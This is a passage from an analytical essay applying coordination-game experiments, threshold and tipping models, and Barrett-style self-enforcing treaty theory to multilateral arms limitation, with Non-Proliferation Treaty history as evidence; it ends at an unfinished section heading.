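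Nearly a third of the players chose 7 in the first round. From the fourth round on, the lowest number in each of the seven large groups was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing 1. When the experimenters stopped charging players for their own number, nearly everyone chose 7, so people had evidently understood which outcome was best. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 settled on 7. Pairs that changed after every round did less well, which suggests that the fixed pairs succeeded partly because the same two people could learn to rely on each other.

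Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results on Coordination*, argues that strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will choose, seems to drive the results, and that the usual refinements of equilibrium do not explain them. In the experiment, one person out of 16 can ruin the outcome for everybody, which is about as strict as such a game can be, so the results do not show that large groups always fail.

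Spiller and Bolle found much more cooperation when four people chose simply whether to contribute. They ran four sets of games, each lasting eight rounds, and reshuffled the groups every round. When all four players had to contribute, average contribution rates ranged from 72% to 97%. In one set, a player could expect to gain by contributing only if they thought each of the other three was at least 74% likely to contribute. Contributions also rose with the required number of contributors, although a higher requirement makes failure easier. One explanation is that free riding is less attractive when the group can spare fewer people. Consistent with this, players who had been pivotal in one round contributed more in the next. A theoretical study, *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011), also finds that small groups coordinate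 better when the risk is high and the requirements for success are strict.

Group size alone may matter less than the 1990 experiment suggests. Spiller and Bolle cite work by Feltovich and Grossman on stag hunts with two to seven players, in which contributions without communication were between 37% and 45% at every group size. But none of these groups had as many as 14 players, and the choices of undergraduates risking about a dollar are a poor guide to how a defence ministry behaves.

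Communication matters in many of these experiments. Spiller and Bolle single out two earlier studies, by van de Kragt and colleagues in 1983 and Palfrey and Rosenthal in 1991, that stress its importance for coordination. In a shared-benefit game, talking lets the players agree on who the m contributors will be. Promises may be less credible between states with weapons. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who plans to defect may still want the others to cooperate, and will then make the same promises as an honest one. This applies to the assurance game in the first section, where a state that arms gets 2 if its neighbour is restrained and only 1 if its neighbour arms too. In the members-only game, a state that stays out gets nothing whatever the others do, so it has no reason to deceive them, and its promises should be more credible.

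### Slightly noisy information

Theorists have tried to predict which equilibrium players will reach without communicating. The most influential attempt is the theory of *global games*, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. It assumes that players never know the payoffs exactly. Each state has a slightly different estimate of what success would be worth, and no state sees the others' estimates.

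Suppose that a state with a very high estimate would join whatever the others did, perhaps because the weapon endangers its owner, and that a state with a very low estimate would stay out whatever they did. A state whose estimate is just below the very high ones knows that others may well have estimates above that level and will therefore join. That makes joining attractive to it too, then to a state with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down. The same reasoning applies to staying out, starting from the very low estimates and working upwards. Under fairly general conditions the two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, leaving one equilibrium instead of two.

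The cutoff is easy to find in the members-only game if the errors are very small. A state whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell where its estimate ranks among the eight, so it is equally likely that any number of the others, from 0 to 7, will join. If all eight must join, the chance of success is 1/8, so success must be worth at least eight times what a state gives up by joining. If six are enough, the chance is 3/8, and success must be worth at least about 2.7 times as much as the state gives up. In general, if m of n states must join, the chance is (n − m + 1)/n. When a state that joins gives up half of what success is worth, the theory predicts that nobody joins in either case, even though every state would be better off if all joined.

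People do not follow the prediction very closely. For the games in which all four players had to contribute, Spiller and Bolle calculate that the theory of global games predicts no contributors, as does an older criterion called risk dominance, which favours the safer equilibrium. At least 72% contributed. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* reports that behaviour was further from the theory's prediction when players had private uncertainty about the payoffs, as in a global game, than when they were uncertain how many players there were. The theory is probably most useful as a warning that a good equilibrium can be fragile even when every government understands its advantages. It also assumes that m is fixed and known, so doubt about m is a separate problem.

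### Trust in a leading state

The players in van Huyck's experiments were uncertain only about each other's choices, as Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. Everyone knew that the others preferred more money to less. Governments often do not know what their rivals want. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd models states that may be security-seeking or expansionist. A security-seeking state would answer restraint with restraint, while an expansionist one would exploit it. Kydd defines trust as the belief that another state prefers to reciprocate.

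The assurance game from the first section shows how much trust two states need. Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability t and will otherwise arm. A's average payoff is 3t from restraint and 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t from arming, so restraint is better when t is above one half. Even if A is entirely peaceful, it may still arm if it thinks the chance that B will restrain itself is 40%.

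Kydd extends the analysis to several states and argues that a strong state can promote cooperation only if the others consider it relatively trustworthy. One tradition in international relations holds instead that a very strong state makes cooperation easier because it can provide the benefits itself or force others to contribute. Kydd's main case is Western Europe between 1945 and 1955, when governments had to decide whether to accept the recovery and rearmament of West Germany. In his account, American efforts to reassure the European allies were essential to the outcome, and neither American generosity nor pressure explains it alone.

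The confidence calculation gives some idea of why a leader matters so much, though this illustration is not Kydd's own model. Suppose that six of eight states must join a members-only limit, that the leader must be one of them, and that a state that joins still gives up half of what success is worth. If a government thinks the leader is less than 50% likely to keep its word, it should stay out, even if it is certain of the other six. If it trusts the leader completely, it needs to be only about 58% confident in each of the other six, down from 64% when any six states will do. Distrust of the leader alone can therefore make the limit fail, but trust in the leader helps only a little unless the other states also tend to follow its example.

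Kydd's historical cases are weaker evidence than his logic, because his models have many equilibria and almost any record of cooperation or conflict would fit one of them. Strength also works against a leading state, because it has more to gain by exploiting the others and so has to work harder to convince them that it will not. Kydd thinks this is possible even between states that strongly distrust each other, if they make gestures that an expansionist state would find too risky, as he believes Mikhail Gorbachev did in the late 1980s. But he also argues that most of the mistrust at the start of the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. If he is right, better communication would not have turned that conflict into an assurance game.

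## States with different thresholds and chain reactions of joining

So far, we have assumed that every state needs the same number of others to restrain themselves before it will. In practice, a state with powerful rivals is likely to wait for more states to join than a state with none. If each new member is enough to meet the next state's threshold, a limit could spread from one state to all of them without any group having to join together.

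### Ten states and one small change

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), mostly using riots as his example. He imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to a person who will riot only if the other 99 do. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

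Ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 joins first, which leads the state with threshold 1 to join. Once those two have joined, the state with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all ten are in.

If the threshold of 1 rises to 2 and the others stay the same, the first state still joins, but every other state needs at least two members before it will join, so membership stops at one. The average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

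Schelling drew the same process as a curve that plots the number of states willing to join against the number that have joined. He called it the "Induced Right Choice" curve, where "Right" is his label for restraint.

| States that have joined | States willing, thresholds 0 to 9 | States willing, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
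| 10 | 10 | 10 |

On a graph, a 45-degree line marks where the number of states willing to be members equals the number that have joined. Membership grows where the curve is above the line, because more states are willing than have joined. Where the curve is below the line, some members would rather leave. Membership can settle only where the two meet, which in the original case is at ten states.

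After the change, the curve meets the line at one member as well as at ten. Universal membership is still an equilibrium, but a chain that starts with no members stops at one. If any one more state joined, the other eight would follow.

Full membership among the original ten is also fragile. If all have joined and the state with threshold 4 leaves for unrelated reasons, the state with threshold 9 sees only eight other members and leaves too. The state with threshold 8 follows, and so on until four members remain. If the state with threshold 0, which is the most willing to join, leaves instead, all the others eventually follow.

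Schelling's new curve shows which equilibria are possible but not how well off anyone is in them, and the same is true of the gap between the two payoff curves. A state may have a low threshold because it cares a lot about its neighbours' weapons, or because it gives up little by limiting its own. So negotiators who knew every state's threshold would still not know what it would take to lower one.

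### Why average willingness says little

Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds in a crowd of 100 people. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. When it was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that value, nearly everyone did, because the wider spread supplied the early joiners that the chain reaction needed. As the spread increased further, the number of rioters fell towards 50, because more people had thresholds that could never be met.

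The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in acting together to how that interest is distributed. For arms limits, this means that a treaty with strong support in a poll of governments could attract only one member, while a treaty with lukewarm support could end up with every government joining.

A chain also breaks if states cannot see who has joined. *To Join or Not to Join* (Chen and Deb, 2016) studies a simpler case in which players decide one after another and all have the same threshold. Each player learns at most how many earlier players joined. Failure is ruled out only if there is a long enough sequence of players in which each one's choice affects what the next observes, and the sequence must be longer when success requires more members. When thresholds differ, visibility presumably matters at every step. Granovetter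 mentions women who adopt family planning without telling anyone, so that others do not know their own thresholds have been passed. Likewise, a government that quietly abandons a weapons programme gives its neighbours no reason to follow.

His model also requires that anyone willing to join at one level of participation stays willing at every higher level. States in the shared-benefit game do not meet this condition because they want to join only when they are pivotal. With enough such states, membership might rise and fall without settling.

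### Conditions that name a rival

Simple thresholds give every member equal weight, but governments rarely do. Granovetter adjusts for this by counting friends twice. Someone who will join a riot only if half of a crowd of 100 is rioting will hold back if only 48 are. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. In computer simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, friendships usually stopped the chain reaction, and for most of the settings tested the most common outcome was a single rioter.

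A government may also refuse to join unless a particular state does, however many others join. In the earlier example of ten states with thresholds from 0 to 9, the states with thresholds 4 and 5 might be rivals that each refuse to join before the other. The first four states would join, but the rivalry would keep the other six out. If the rivals joined on the same day, the remaining four would follow. France and Germany made roughly this kind of demand on each other at Geneva in 1932.

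A condition can block the chain even if only one of two rivals sets it. If the state with threshold 4 refuses to join before the state with threshold 5, neither joins, because the second state needs five members and there are only four. If only the state with threshold 5 sets such a condition, nothing changes, because its rival joins first anyway. A condition does the most damage when the state it names is more reluctant to join than the state that sets it.

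Governments can try to overcome such doubts by reassuring one another. De Jaegher (2016), in *Endogenous thresholds and assurance networks in collective action*, analyses a stag hunt in which players with different thresholds exchange assurances that they will act. The players must then work out who should seek assurance from whom. Players with the same threshold may turn to each other, or reluctant players may seek assurance from willing ones without giving any in return, but neither pattern is inevitable. De Jaegher proposes that the players form a core as large as the highest threshold, with everyone else on the periphery.

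If one state needed nine partners and the rest needed no more than four, the core would have nine members if the agreement included the reluctant state and four if it did not. Leaving out one very reluctant state could therefore make a treaty much easier to negotiate, unless that state's participation is the others' main reason for wanting a treaty.

### Which states can tip the rest

Heal and Kunreuther (2010) define a tipping set as a group of states whose commitment to join makes universal membership the only equilibrium. They assume that each state that joins makes joining more attractive to every other state by at least some minimum amount.

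In one of their examples, ten players are numbered 1 to 10. A player that joins gets a payoff of 1 for each other member, and a player that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number. Player 1 therefore needs one other member before it will join, player 2 needs two, and player 9 needs nine, so nobody will go first. If player 10 joins anyway, player 1 follows, then player 2, and so on until all ten are in. If player 5 goes first instead, players 1 to 4 follow, but player 6 needs six members and there are only five. Only player 10 can start a chain that brings in everyone.

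Player 10 can also destroy the arrangement by leaving, because player 9 then has only eight fellow members and leaves too. Heal and Kunreuther call universal membership an equilibrium of this game, but their payoffs do not quite support that, because player 10 gets 9 inside and 9.1 outside. It would need a payment of just over 0.1 to stay. The others could easily afford this, since even player 9 is 0.81 better off than if nobody joined.

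Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, apply the idea to treaties. They show that a tipping set exists if joining becomes cheaper as more states join, if staying out has a cost that does not fall as membership grows, and if staying out eventually costs more than joining. In their view, the United States tipped the world towards unleaded petrol by paying to find a substitute for lead and work out how to modify engines, so that other countries had only to adapt their refineries. The European Union adopted climate limits and urged others to follow, but they did not, so the paper concludes that the EU is not a tipping set by itself, though it may be part of one.

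The paper assumes that members and outsiders benefit equally from a treaty, so only the costs affect the decision to join. This assumption may not hold for arms limits if states arm mainly to gain superiority. There may then be no small group whose example the others would follow.

### Weaker commitments as stepping stones

States might also have a weaker option, such as accepting inspections without scrapping any weapons. Schelling considers such three-way choices near the end of his paper. In the earlier illustration with eleven states, a state received 2x from arming and 3x − 6 from restraint when x others restrained themselves, so no state would go first. We can add a weaker commitment that yields 2x + 1 and assume, as Schelling does, that it benefits the other states exactly as much as full restraint.

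The weaker commitment is better than arming at every value of x, so all eleven states adopt it. Each then sees ten others committed and could get 24 from full restraint instead of 21, so they all switch to it. Without the weaker commitment, they might all have stayed armed.

Schelling draws three versions of this choice, and in all of them the weaker commitment helps as long as the stronger one is also available. In one version, if the stronger commitment is unavailable, everyone can end up with the weaker one and be worse off than if nobody had adopted it, yet nobody can gain by leaving on their own. A partial ban might have this effect if it drove states into a more expensive race in other weapons but also penalised any state that quit.

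The assumption that both commitments are equally reassuring is optimistic. Suppose the weaker one reassures other states only half as much. When all eleven states have adopted it, the ten others reassure each state as much as five fully restrained states would. The weaker commitment is then worth 11 to each state, arming 10 and full restraint 9, so the states stay at the weaker commitment. This is much better than the 0 they get if all arm, but five of them would have to move to full restraint together before the rest would follow.

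Regional agreements may have been stepping stones to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for Argentina and Brazil. Both countries resisted the treaty for more than two decades, but they set up a joint nuclear inspection agency in 1991 and were both bound by Latin America's regional ban on nuclear weapons by 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both had also replaced military governments with civilian ones in the 1980s, so the regional agreements may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause of joining the treaty.

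### Who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and when

Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew in a way that resembles a chain reaction. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states ratified it. It had about 140 parties in 1990 and 178 in 1995, and has about 190 today.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and France in August. Both had stayed out while well over 100 other states joined, then came in within five months of each other, just after the Cold War ended. It would be quite a coincidence if their thresholds had been so high and so close together. Joining also required little of them, because the treaty let recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and France had already promised in 1968 to behave as if it were a party.

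More than a dozen of the states that joined between 1990 and 1995 had just become independent of the Soviet Union. Ukraine, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, joined in 1994 in a bargain that included security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Other states joined partly under pressure from allies. South Korea ratified in 1975, when the United States and Canada were pressing it to give up its nuclear ambitions.

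Five members of the European Communities, including West Germany and Italy, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same day in May 1975. States that will each join only if the others do could all join this way, without any of them going first. But the five had also been negotiating common inspection terms, and they may not have needed further reassurance once those were settled.

Some governments made joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conditional on a particular rival or neighbour joining. Pakistan long said it would join if India did, but India objected that the treaty let five powers, including China, keep their nuclear weapons, and neither country has joined. Egypt signed in 1968 but withheld ratification because Israel stayed out, then ratified in 1981 even though Israel still had not joined. South Africa said in 1990 that it would join if its neighbours did, and it joined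 in July 1991, soon after Zambia and Tanzania. By then its government had already decided to dismantle its small nuclear arsenal, so the condition may have been a bargaining position.

### The nuclear cascades that did not happen

A chain reaction can also lead states to arm. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. In 2004, a United Nations panel warned of a "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not follow, and there are still only nine nuclear states.

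The clearest chain is in Asia. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, weeks after India's second round of tests. India and Pakistan each had a particular rival in mind, and the total number of nuclear states probably mattered much less. Even here the order of tests is misleading, because Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India but before India's first test.

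The threshold model allows a chain to stop at any gap in the thresholds, so the failed predictions do not refute it. They do suggest that forecasters cannot reliably predict a cascade from one new nuclear state unless they also know which states would respond to it. The predictions may also have helped prevent a cascade, since fear of a world with many nuclear states was one reason for the treaty.

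### Telling a chain reaction from a common cause

A shared outside cause can produce what looks like a chain reaction. Granovetter illustrates this with an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain, without copying one another. The end of the Cold War may have been such a cause for many of the accessions of the early 1990s.

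Thresholds are compatible with outside influences, which in Granovetter's account help determine a person's threshold. An American security guarantee might lower a government's threshold from 60 other members to 10, or to none. The number of members matters only if the government would still wait for others with the guarantee in place. If nearly every state would either join alone or never join, the model is of little interest.

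The order in which states joined cannot test the threshold model, because one can always assign the fortieth state to join a threshold of 39. Granovetter calls this procedure tautological. He suggests a better test: relate thresholds to people's characteristics in some places, then use the results to predict what happens in others. David Dozier tried this with the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 to make predictions about the other five. The threshold model did better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of those characteristics may have been measured only after the women had adopted family planning, which weakens the result.

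Arms treaties are harder to test in this way. Thresholds vary by situation, so knowing a state's threshold for a chemical weapons ban may be little help in estimating its threshold for a nuclear one. Researchers can also observe only one course of events for each treaty.

States' responses to unmet conditions and withdrawals offer some evidence about their thresholds. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 even though Israel had not joined, so Israel's membership was not essential to Egypt by then, though it may have been before the two countries made peace in 1979. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and no other party followed. That would be surprising if thresholds were spread as evenly as in the ten-state example. It could mean that most members never cared how many others belonged, or that their thresholds were far below the current membership. South Korea and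 Japan are a stronger test because North Korea is the state whose restraint they would have made a condition. Both stayed in the treaty under American protection, which suggests that the alliance mattered more to them than North Korea's membership.

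## How large a treaty can grow when no one can compel membership

States that join a treaty can lead others to join only if those others prefer to be members once enough states have joined. In a prisoner's dilemma, no state has this preference, because each does better outside the treaty however many others have joined. Economists who study environmental treaties have asked how many states would still join in that situation if no authority could compel them.

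The conditions for a stable treaty come from the theory of cartels. Firms in a cartel hold back production to keep the price up, while a firm outside can sell as much as it likes at that price, so it is not obvious why any firm stays in. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces two conditions to a 1983 paper on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. A treaty is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving and *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining. A treaty that meets both conditions with no authority above the states is *self-enforcing*. The economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the idea in two models. In both, treaties improved little on having no cooperation when many countries shared the resource.

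### Three members, whether there are five states or twenty

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a version simple enough to work out by hand. States first choose whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and do so only if it benefits them as a group. Each outsider decides for itself. Barrett assumes that no member cheats.

Suppose, for illustration, that each state that restrains itself gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, but loses 2.5 by doing so. A state that restrains itself on its own initiative always has a net loss of 1.5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

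| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 (they keep arming) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 17.5 | no outsiders |

Two members would each get −0.5 from restraint, so they would keep arming. Three members each get 0.5 from restraint. If one of them leaves, the other two go back to arming and the leaver gets 0, so nobody leaves. An outsider to this three-member treaty gets 3 but would get 1.5 as the fourth member, so nobody joins. In any treaty with more than three members, a member gains 1.5 by leaving, because the remaining members still find restraint worthwhile.

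The stable treaty has three members whether there are five states or twenty, because the calculation does not depend on the total number of states. With twenty states, each member gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 3, but each state would get 17.5 if all twenty joined.

Three is also Schelling's viable number here, the smallest group that does better than if nobody restrained itself. The numbers match because members restrain themselves only when their group is viable, and a group of exactly the viable size stops being viable if anyone leaves. In Schelling's diagram, a member of such a group still gains by leaving, because Schelling holds the other members' choices fixed. Barrett lets them reconsider, which makes every member pivotal, as in the shared-benefit game. Here, though, the required number comes from the members' own willingness to abandon restraint when too few remain.

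The model does not determine which three states join, and each would rather be one of the seventeen that stay out. Barrett shows that if states choose one after another, the first seventeen stay out, leaving the last three to join, which gives governments a reason to announce a refusal early. He also assumes that a state joins when joining makes no difference to it. Without that assumption, having no members could also be a stable outcome, since the first state to join would gain nothing.

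### The largest treaties gain the least

In this version of the model, the stable size is the smallest whole number above a state's loss from restraint divided by the benefit its restraint gives each state. A larger loss therefore makes the stable treaty larger, but it also reduces what the states would gain if all of them joined, as the figures for twenty states show.

| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain from the stable treaty | Total gain if all twenty joined |
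|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 52.5 | 350 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 105 | 210 |
| 15.5 | 16 | 72 | 90 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

When each state gives up 19.5 by restraining itself, all twenty join and the treaty collapses if any one leaves, but each is only 0.5 better off. In Barrett's own extreme case, each of 150 countries gives up 149 to cooperate, and its cooperation brings every country a benefit of 1. All 150 can sustain full cooperation, but each gets back only 150 for the 149 it gives up. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

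"Little to gain" means little beyond what states would gain by acting on their own. Barrett thinks this was true of the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. The ban was worth so much to the industrial countries that each would have wanted its own even if no other country had followed, so a treaty added little, although the gain from the ban itself was enormous.

A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed anything. FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, asked whether the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, each signed by about 150 countries, achieved full cooperation or "merely codify the non-cooperative outcomes".

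A good record of compliance is also weak evidence that a treaty achieves much. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally keep to their treaties because international norms require it, and that formal penalties are rarely needed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because states avoid treaties that ask much of them. Barrett's model accepts the Chayeses' point by assuming perfect compliance, yet only three of twenty states join. Under international law, states must honour the treaties they have joined, but no norm obliges them to join any.

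### Strict terms or wide membership

In the model, all states are alike and restraint is all or nothing. Real negotiators can loosen the terms to attract more members. Suppose ten states have 100 missiles each, and the strictest limit they would accept is 10 missiles for the first, 20 for the second, and so on up to 100 for the last. A common limit of 100 attracts all ten states but removes no missiles. A limit of 30 attracts three states and removes 210 missiles. A limit of 50 removes the most, 250 missiles, even though only half the states join.

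Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group that begins with the states keenest to cooperate and admits the others later can end up with stricter terms than one that includes every state from the start and so lets the reluctant ones help write the rules.

Gilligan (2004) doubts that the trade-off is general, because in his analysis it arises when all members must adopt the same policy. If the ten states could have different limits, all of them could join, each at the strictest limit it would accept, and together they would remove 450 missiles. Arms treaties have sometimes set unequal limits, such as the 5:5:3 ratio for the American, British and Japanese fleets, but these are hard to agree on because they also fix who is stronger.

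Trade policy offers some evidence of the trade-off. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, Bearce and Eldredge used statistical models of trade between pairs of countries to study the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization. They found that each did less to promote trade among its members as its membership grew. This is consistent with the argument, though the countries that joined later may simply have had less to gain from freer trade.

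Counting members can also understate how much of an activity a treaty covers. The Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals.

### Repeated play and foresight

Barrett derives his three-member treaty from a game that states play once, but governments deal with one another for decades. If the game were repeated and every state threatened to arm forever once anyone cheated, a sufficiently patient state would never cheat, however many states there were. Barrett objects that nobody would carry out the threat, because after a violation all the states would do better to resume cooperating.

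He looks instead for a punishment that the other states would want to carry out. Under a rule called Getting-Even, a state that has armed for one period must restrain itself for one period while all the others arm, and then cooperation resumes. With the payoffs above, each punisher gets 1 during that period. Forgiving at once would give each of them 0.5 with three states, 1.5 with four and 17.5 with twenty, so full cooperation is again limited to three states at most. Having only some of the others punish does not help, because those who kept restraining themselves would prefer to forgive immediately.

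This result depends on states always forgiving a cheat when that benefits them jointly. Barrett leaves out the possibility that a government might punish a cheat, even when doing so harms it, to protect its reputation in other disputes. Grabisch and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Karp and Sakamoto in which an effective agreement can emerge among countries that cannot commit themselves for long but discuss what would happen if they reopened negotiations.

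Another objection is that Barrett's states are short-sighted. A member thinking of leaving a four-member treaty considers how the other three will respond, but in a larger treaty it should also consider whether its departure will lead others to leave. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis studied such farsighted states in 2006. In the illustration, farsightedness allows much larger treaties to hold. A member of a six-member treaty gets 3.5. If it leaves, the five remaining members each have a reason to leave in turn, and the treaty shrinks until it reaches three. The first to leave would end up with 3, so it stays. By the same reasoning, treaties of nine, twelve, fifteen and eighteen members also hold. When eighteen of the twenty states join, each member gets 15.5 and each of the two outsiders gets 18.

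Theorists who start from cooperative games go further and assume that any departure destroys the whole treaty. Under that assumption, a state that leaves a treaty of all twenty gets 0 instead of 17.5, so all twenty stay. The same payoffs can support three, eighteen or twenty members, depending on what a state expects to happen after it leaves. Arms control offers limited guidance on which expectation is right. No other party followed North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that a government should not assume one departure would destroy a large treaty.

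### Payments and unequal states

Members might also pay outsiders to join. Carraro and Siniscalco examined this in a 1993 paper reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research institute Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei. In their example, a fourth member would raise the payoff of each of the first three by 1 but lose 1.5 itself. The three could together pay it slightly more than 1.5 and still come out ahead. But each of them could then do better by leaving, for a payoff of 3, so the larger treaty is not stable. Carraro and Siniscalco prove that, in general, members cannot enlarge a stable treaty by paying newcomers out of their own gains if no state can bind itself to stay. Schofield argued that a profitable group can keep growing through such payments, and Zagare applied this argument to arms races. That argument therefore needs some form of commitment too.

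If the original three could bind themselves to restraint, they could afford to pay all seventeen other states to join. Each newcomer would need about 1.5 to keep it from leaving, or about 25.5 in all, while the three would together gain 51 from the larger membership. The three would end up with 9 each, less than the newcomers' 19 but far more than the 0.5 each would get without them. But any of the three would gain by breaking its promise. Paying a rival to disarm is also riskier than paying it to cut pollution, since it may spend the money on weapons the treaty does not cover.

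Differences between states have mixed effects on treaties. Grabisch and colleagues report a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large treaties can be stable if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries contribute little, so adding them increases membership much more than protection. In arms limitation, inequality could help because a few states often own most of the weapons. A treaty joined by only three of twenty states could be a good result if those three have nearly all the battleships, though it would be a poor one if all twenty were equally armed.

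Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can also enlarge the stable treaty. In the illustration, any exit cost above 1.5 would keep all twenty states in once they had joined, but it would not persuade them to join. Treaty clauses and trade penalties are two practical ways to change the stable size.

### Pollution and weapons

Barrett designed the model for goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a stable climate. An outsider in his model benefits without contributing but does the members no further harm, whereas an armed outsider may threaten them.

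Suppose each armed outsider reduces each restrained state's payoff by a further 0.3. Among twenty states, a treaty of six would now leave each member 0.7 worse off from restraint, while a treaty of seven would leave each 0.6 better off, so the stable treaty has seven members. Among five states it has four. The total number of states now matters because each one outside the treaty lowers the members' payoffs. This exposure makes the stable treaty larger only because smaller treaties now leave their members worse off.

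A short military lead may also be worth much more than a short period of polluting while others cut back. In the original three-member treaty, suppose the other two take a year to notice that a member has left and to rearm. The leaver gets 2 that year instead of 0.5, then loses 0.5 a year for as long as the treaty would have lasted. Three years of these losses cancel the gain, so a patient polluter would stay. But a state that used the year to seize territory or force a concession might keep what it had taken. This temptation is hard to resist for members of a treaty of the minimum size, because each gets so little from staying.

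Retaliation probably works better in arms treaties than in environmental ones. Carraro and Siniscalco doubt that countries would answer a defection by polluting more, because much of the investment in cleaner production is irreversible, and the extra pollution would hurt the country that caused it and could not be aimed at the defector. A state that rearms against a defector is protecting itself, so its threat to rearm is easier to believe. It can also direct some of the effort, such as border defences, at one neighbour. But other weapons cannot be confined to one target. A bomber built to deter an outsider may also be able to reach the other members, which gives them a reason to rearm.

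## Clauses that bring a treaty into force only when enough states have ratified

In Barrett's model, a treaty among twenty states shrinks to three members because whenever one leaves, the others keep the treaty going. Negotiators can try to prevent this by setting how many states must ratify before the treaty enters into force, the one threshold they choose themselves. Nearly all environmental treaties set such a minimum. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a survey by Rutz that found a negligible number of treaties without one.

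### Ratifying without the risk of disarming alone

*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) describes ratification under such a clause as a conditional commitment, which lapses if too few countries ratify. The condition greatly reduces the confidence a state needs in the others. In the earlier game in which all eight states had to join, a state gained 5 if the limit succeeded and lost 5 if it failed, so it had to be about 91% confident in each of the others. If the treaty binds nobody until all eight have ratified, a state that ratifies has not given up any weapons if the treaty fails. Suppose it loses only 0.1, for the effort of getting the treaty through its parliament. It then needs only a 2% chance of success, which means being about 57% confident in each of the other seven.

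The clause can also deal with free riding. In Barrett's model of twenty states, each state's restraint adds 1 to every state's payoff, including its own, but also subtracts 2.5 from its own. If the treaty requires all twenty to ratify, any one of them can keep it from taking effect. When the others ratify, a state gets 17.5 if it ratifies too and 0 if it refuses. When another state refuses, it gets 0 either way, so ratifying never leaves it worse off.

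A lower number also works, but less well.

| Ratifications required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 175 |
| 19 | 16.5 | 19 | 332.5 |
| 20 | 17.5 | no outsiders | 350 |

If the treaty requires ten states, an eleventh would lose 1.5 by ratifying. Gerber and colleagues find that, as in the shared-benefit game, either exactly the required number join or the arrangement fails. In Peña and Nöldeke's terms, a clause removes fear whatever number it requires, but it removes greed only if it requires every state to ratify.

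Failure remains an equilibrium even when the treaty requires all twenty states to ratify, because if two or more refuse, none of them can bring it into force alone. Gerber and colleagues argue that this equilibrium is unstable, since a state that expects failure loses nothing by ratifying.

*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* models a ratification threshold for identical countries that promise a minimum cut in pollution. The threshold determines how many countries take part, and even an agreement among all of them can enter into force. Countries outside the agreement respond by cutting less than they would have without it, but the total cut is still larger.

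### Whether the others would really drop the treaty

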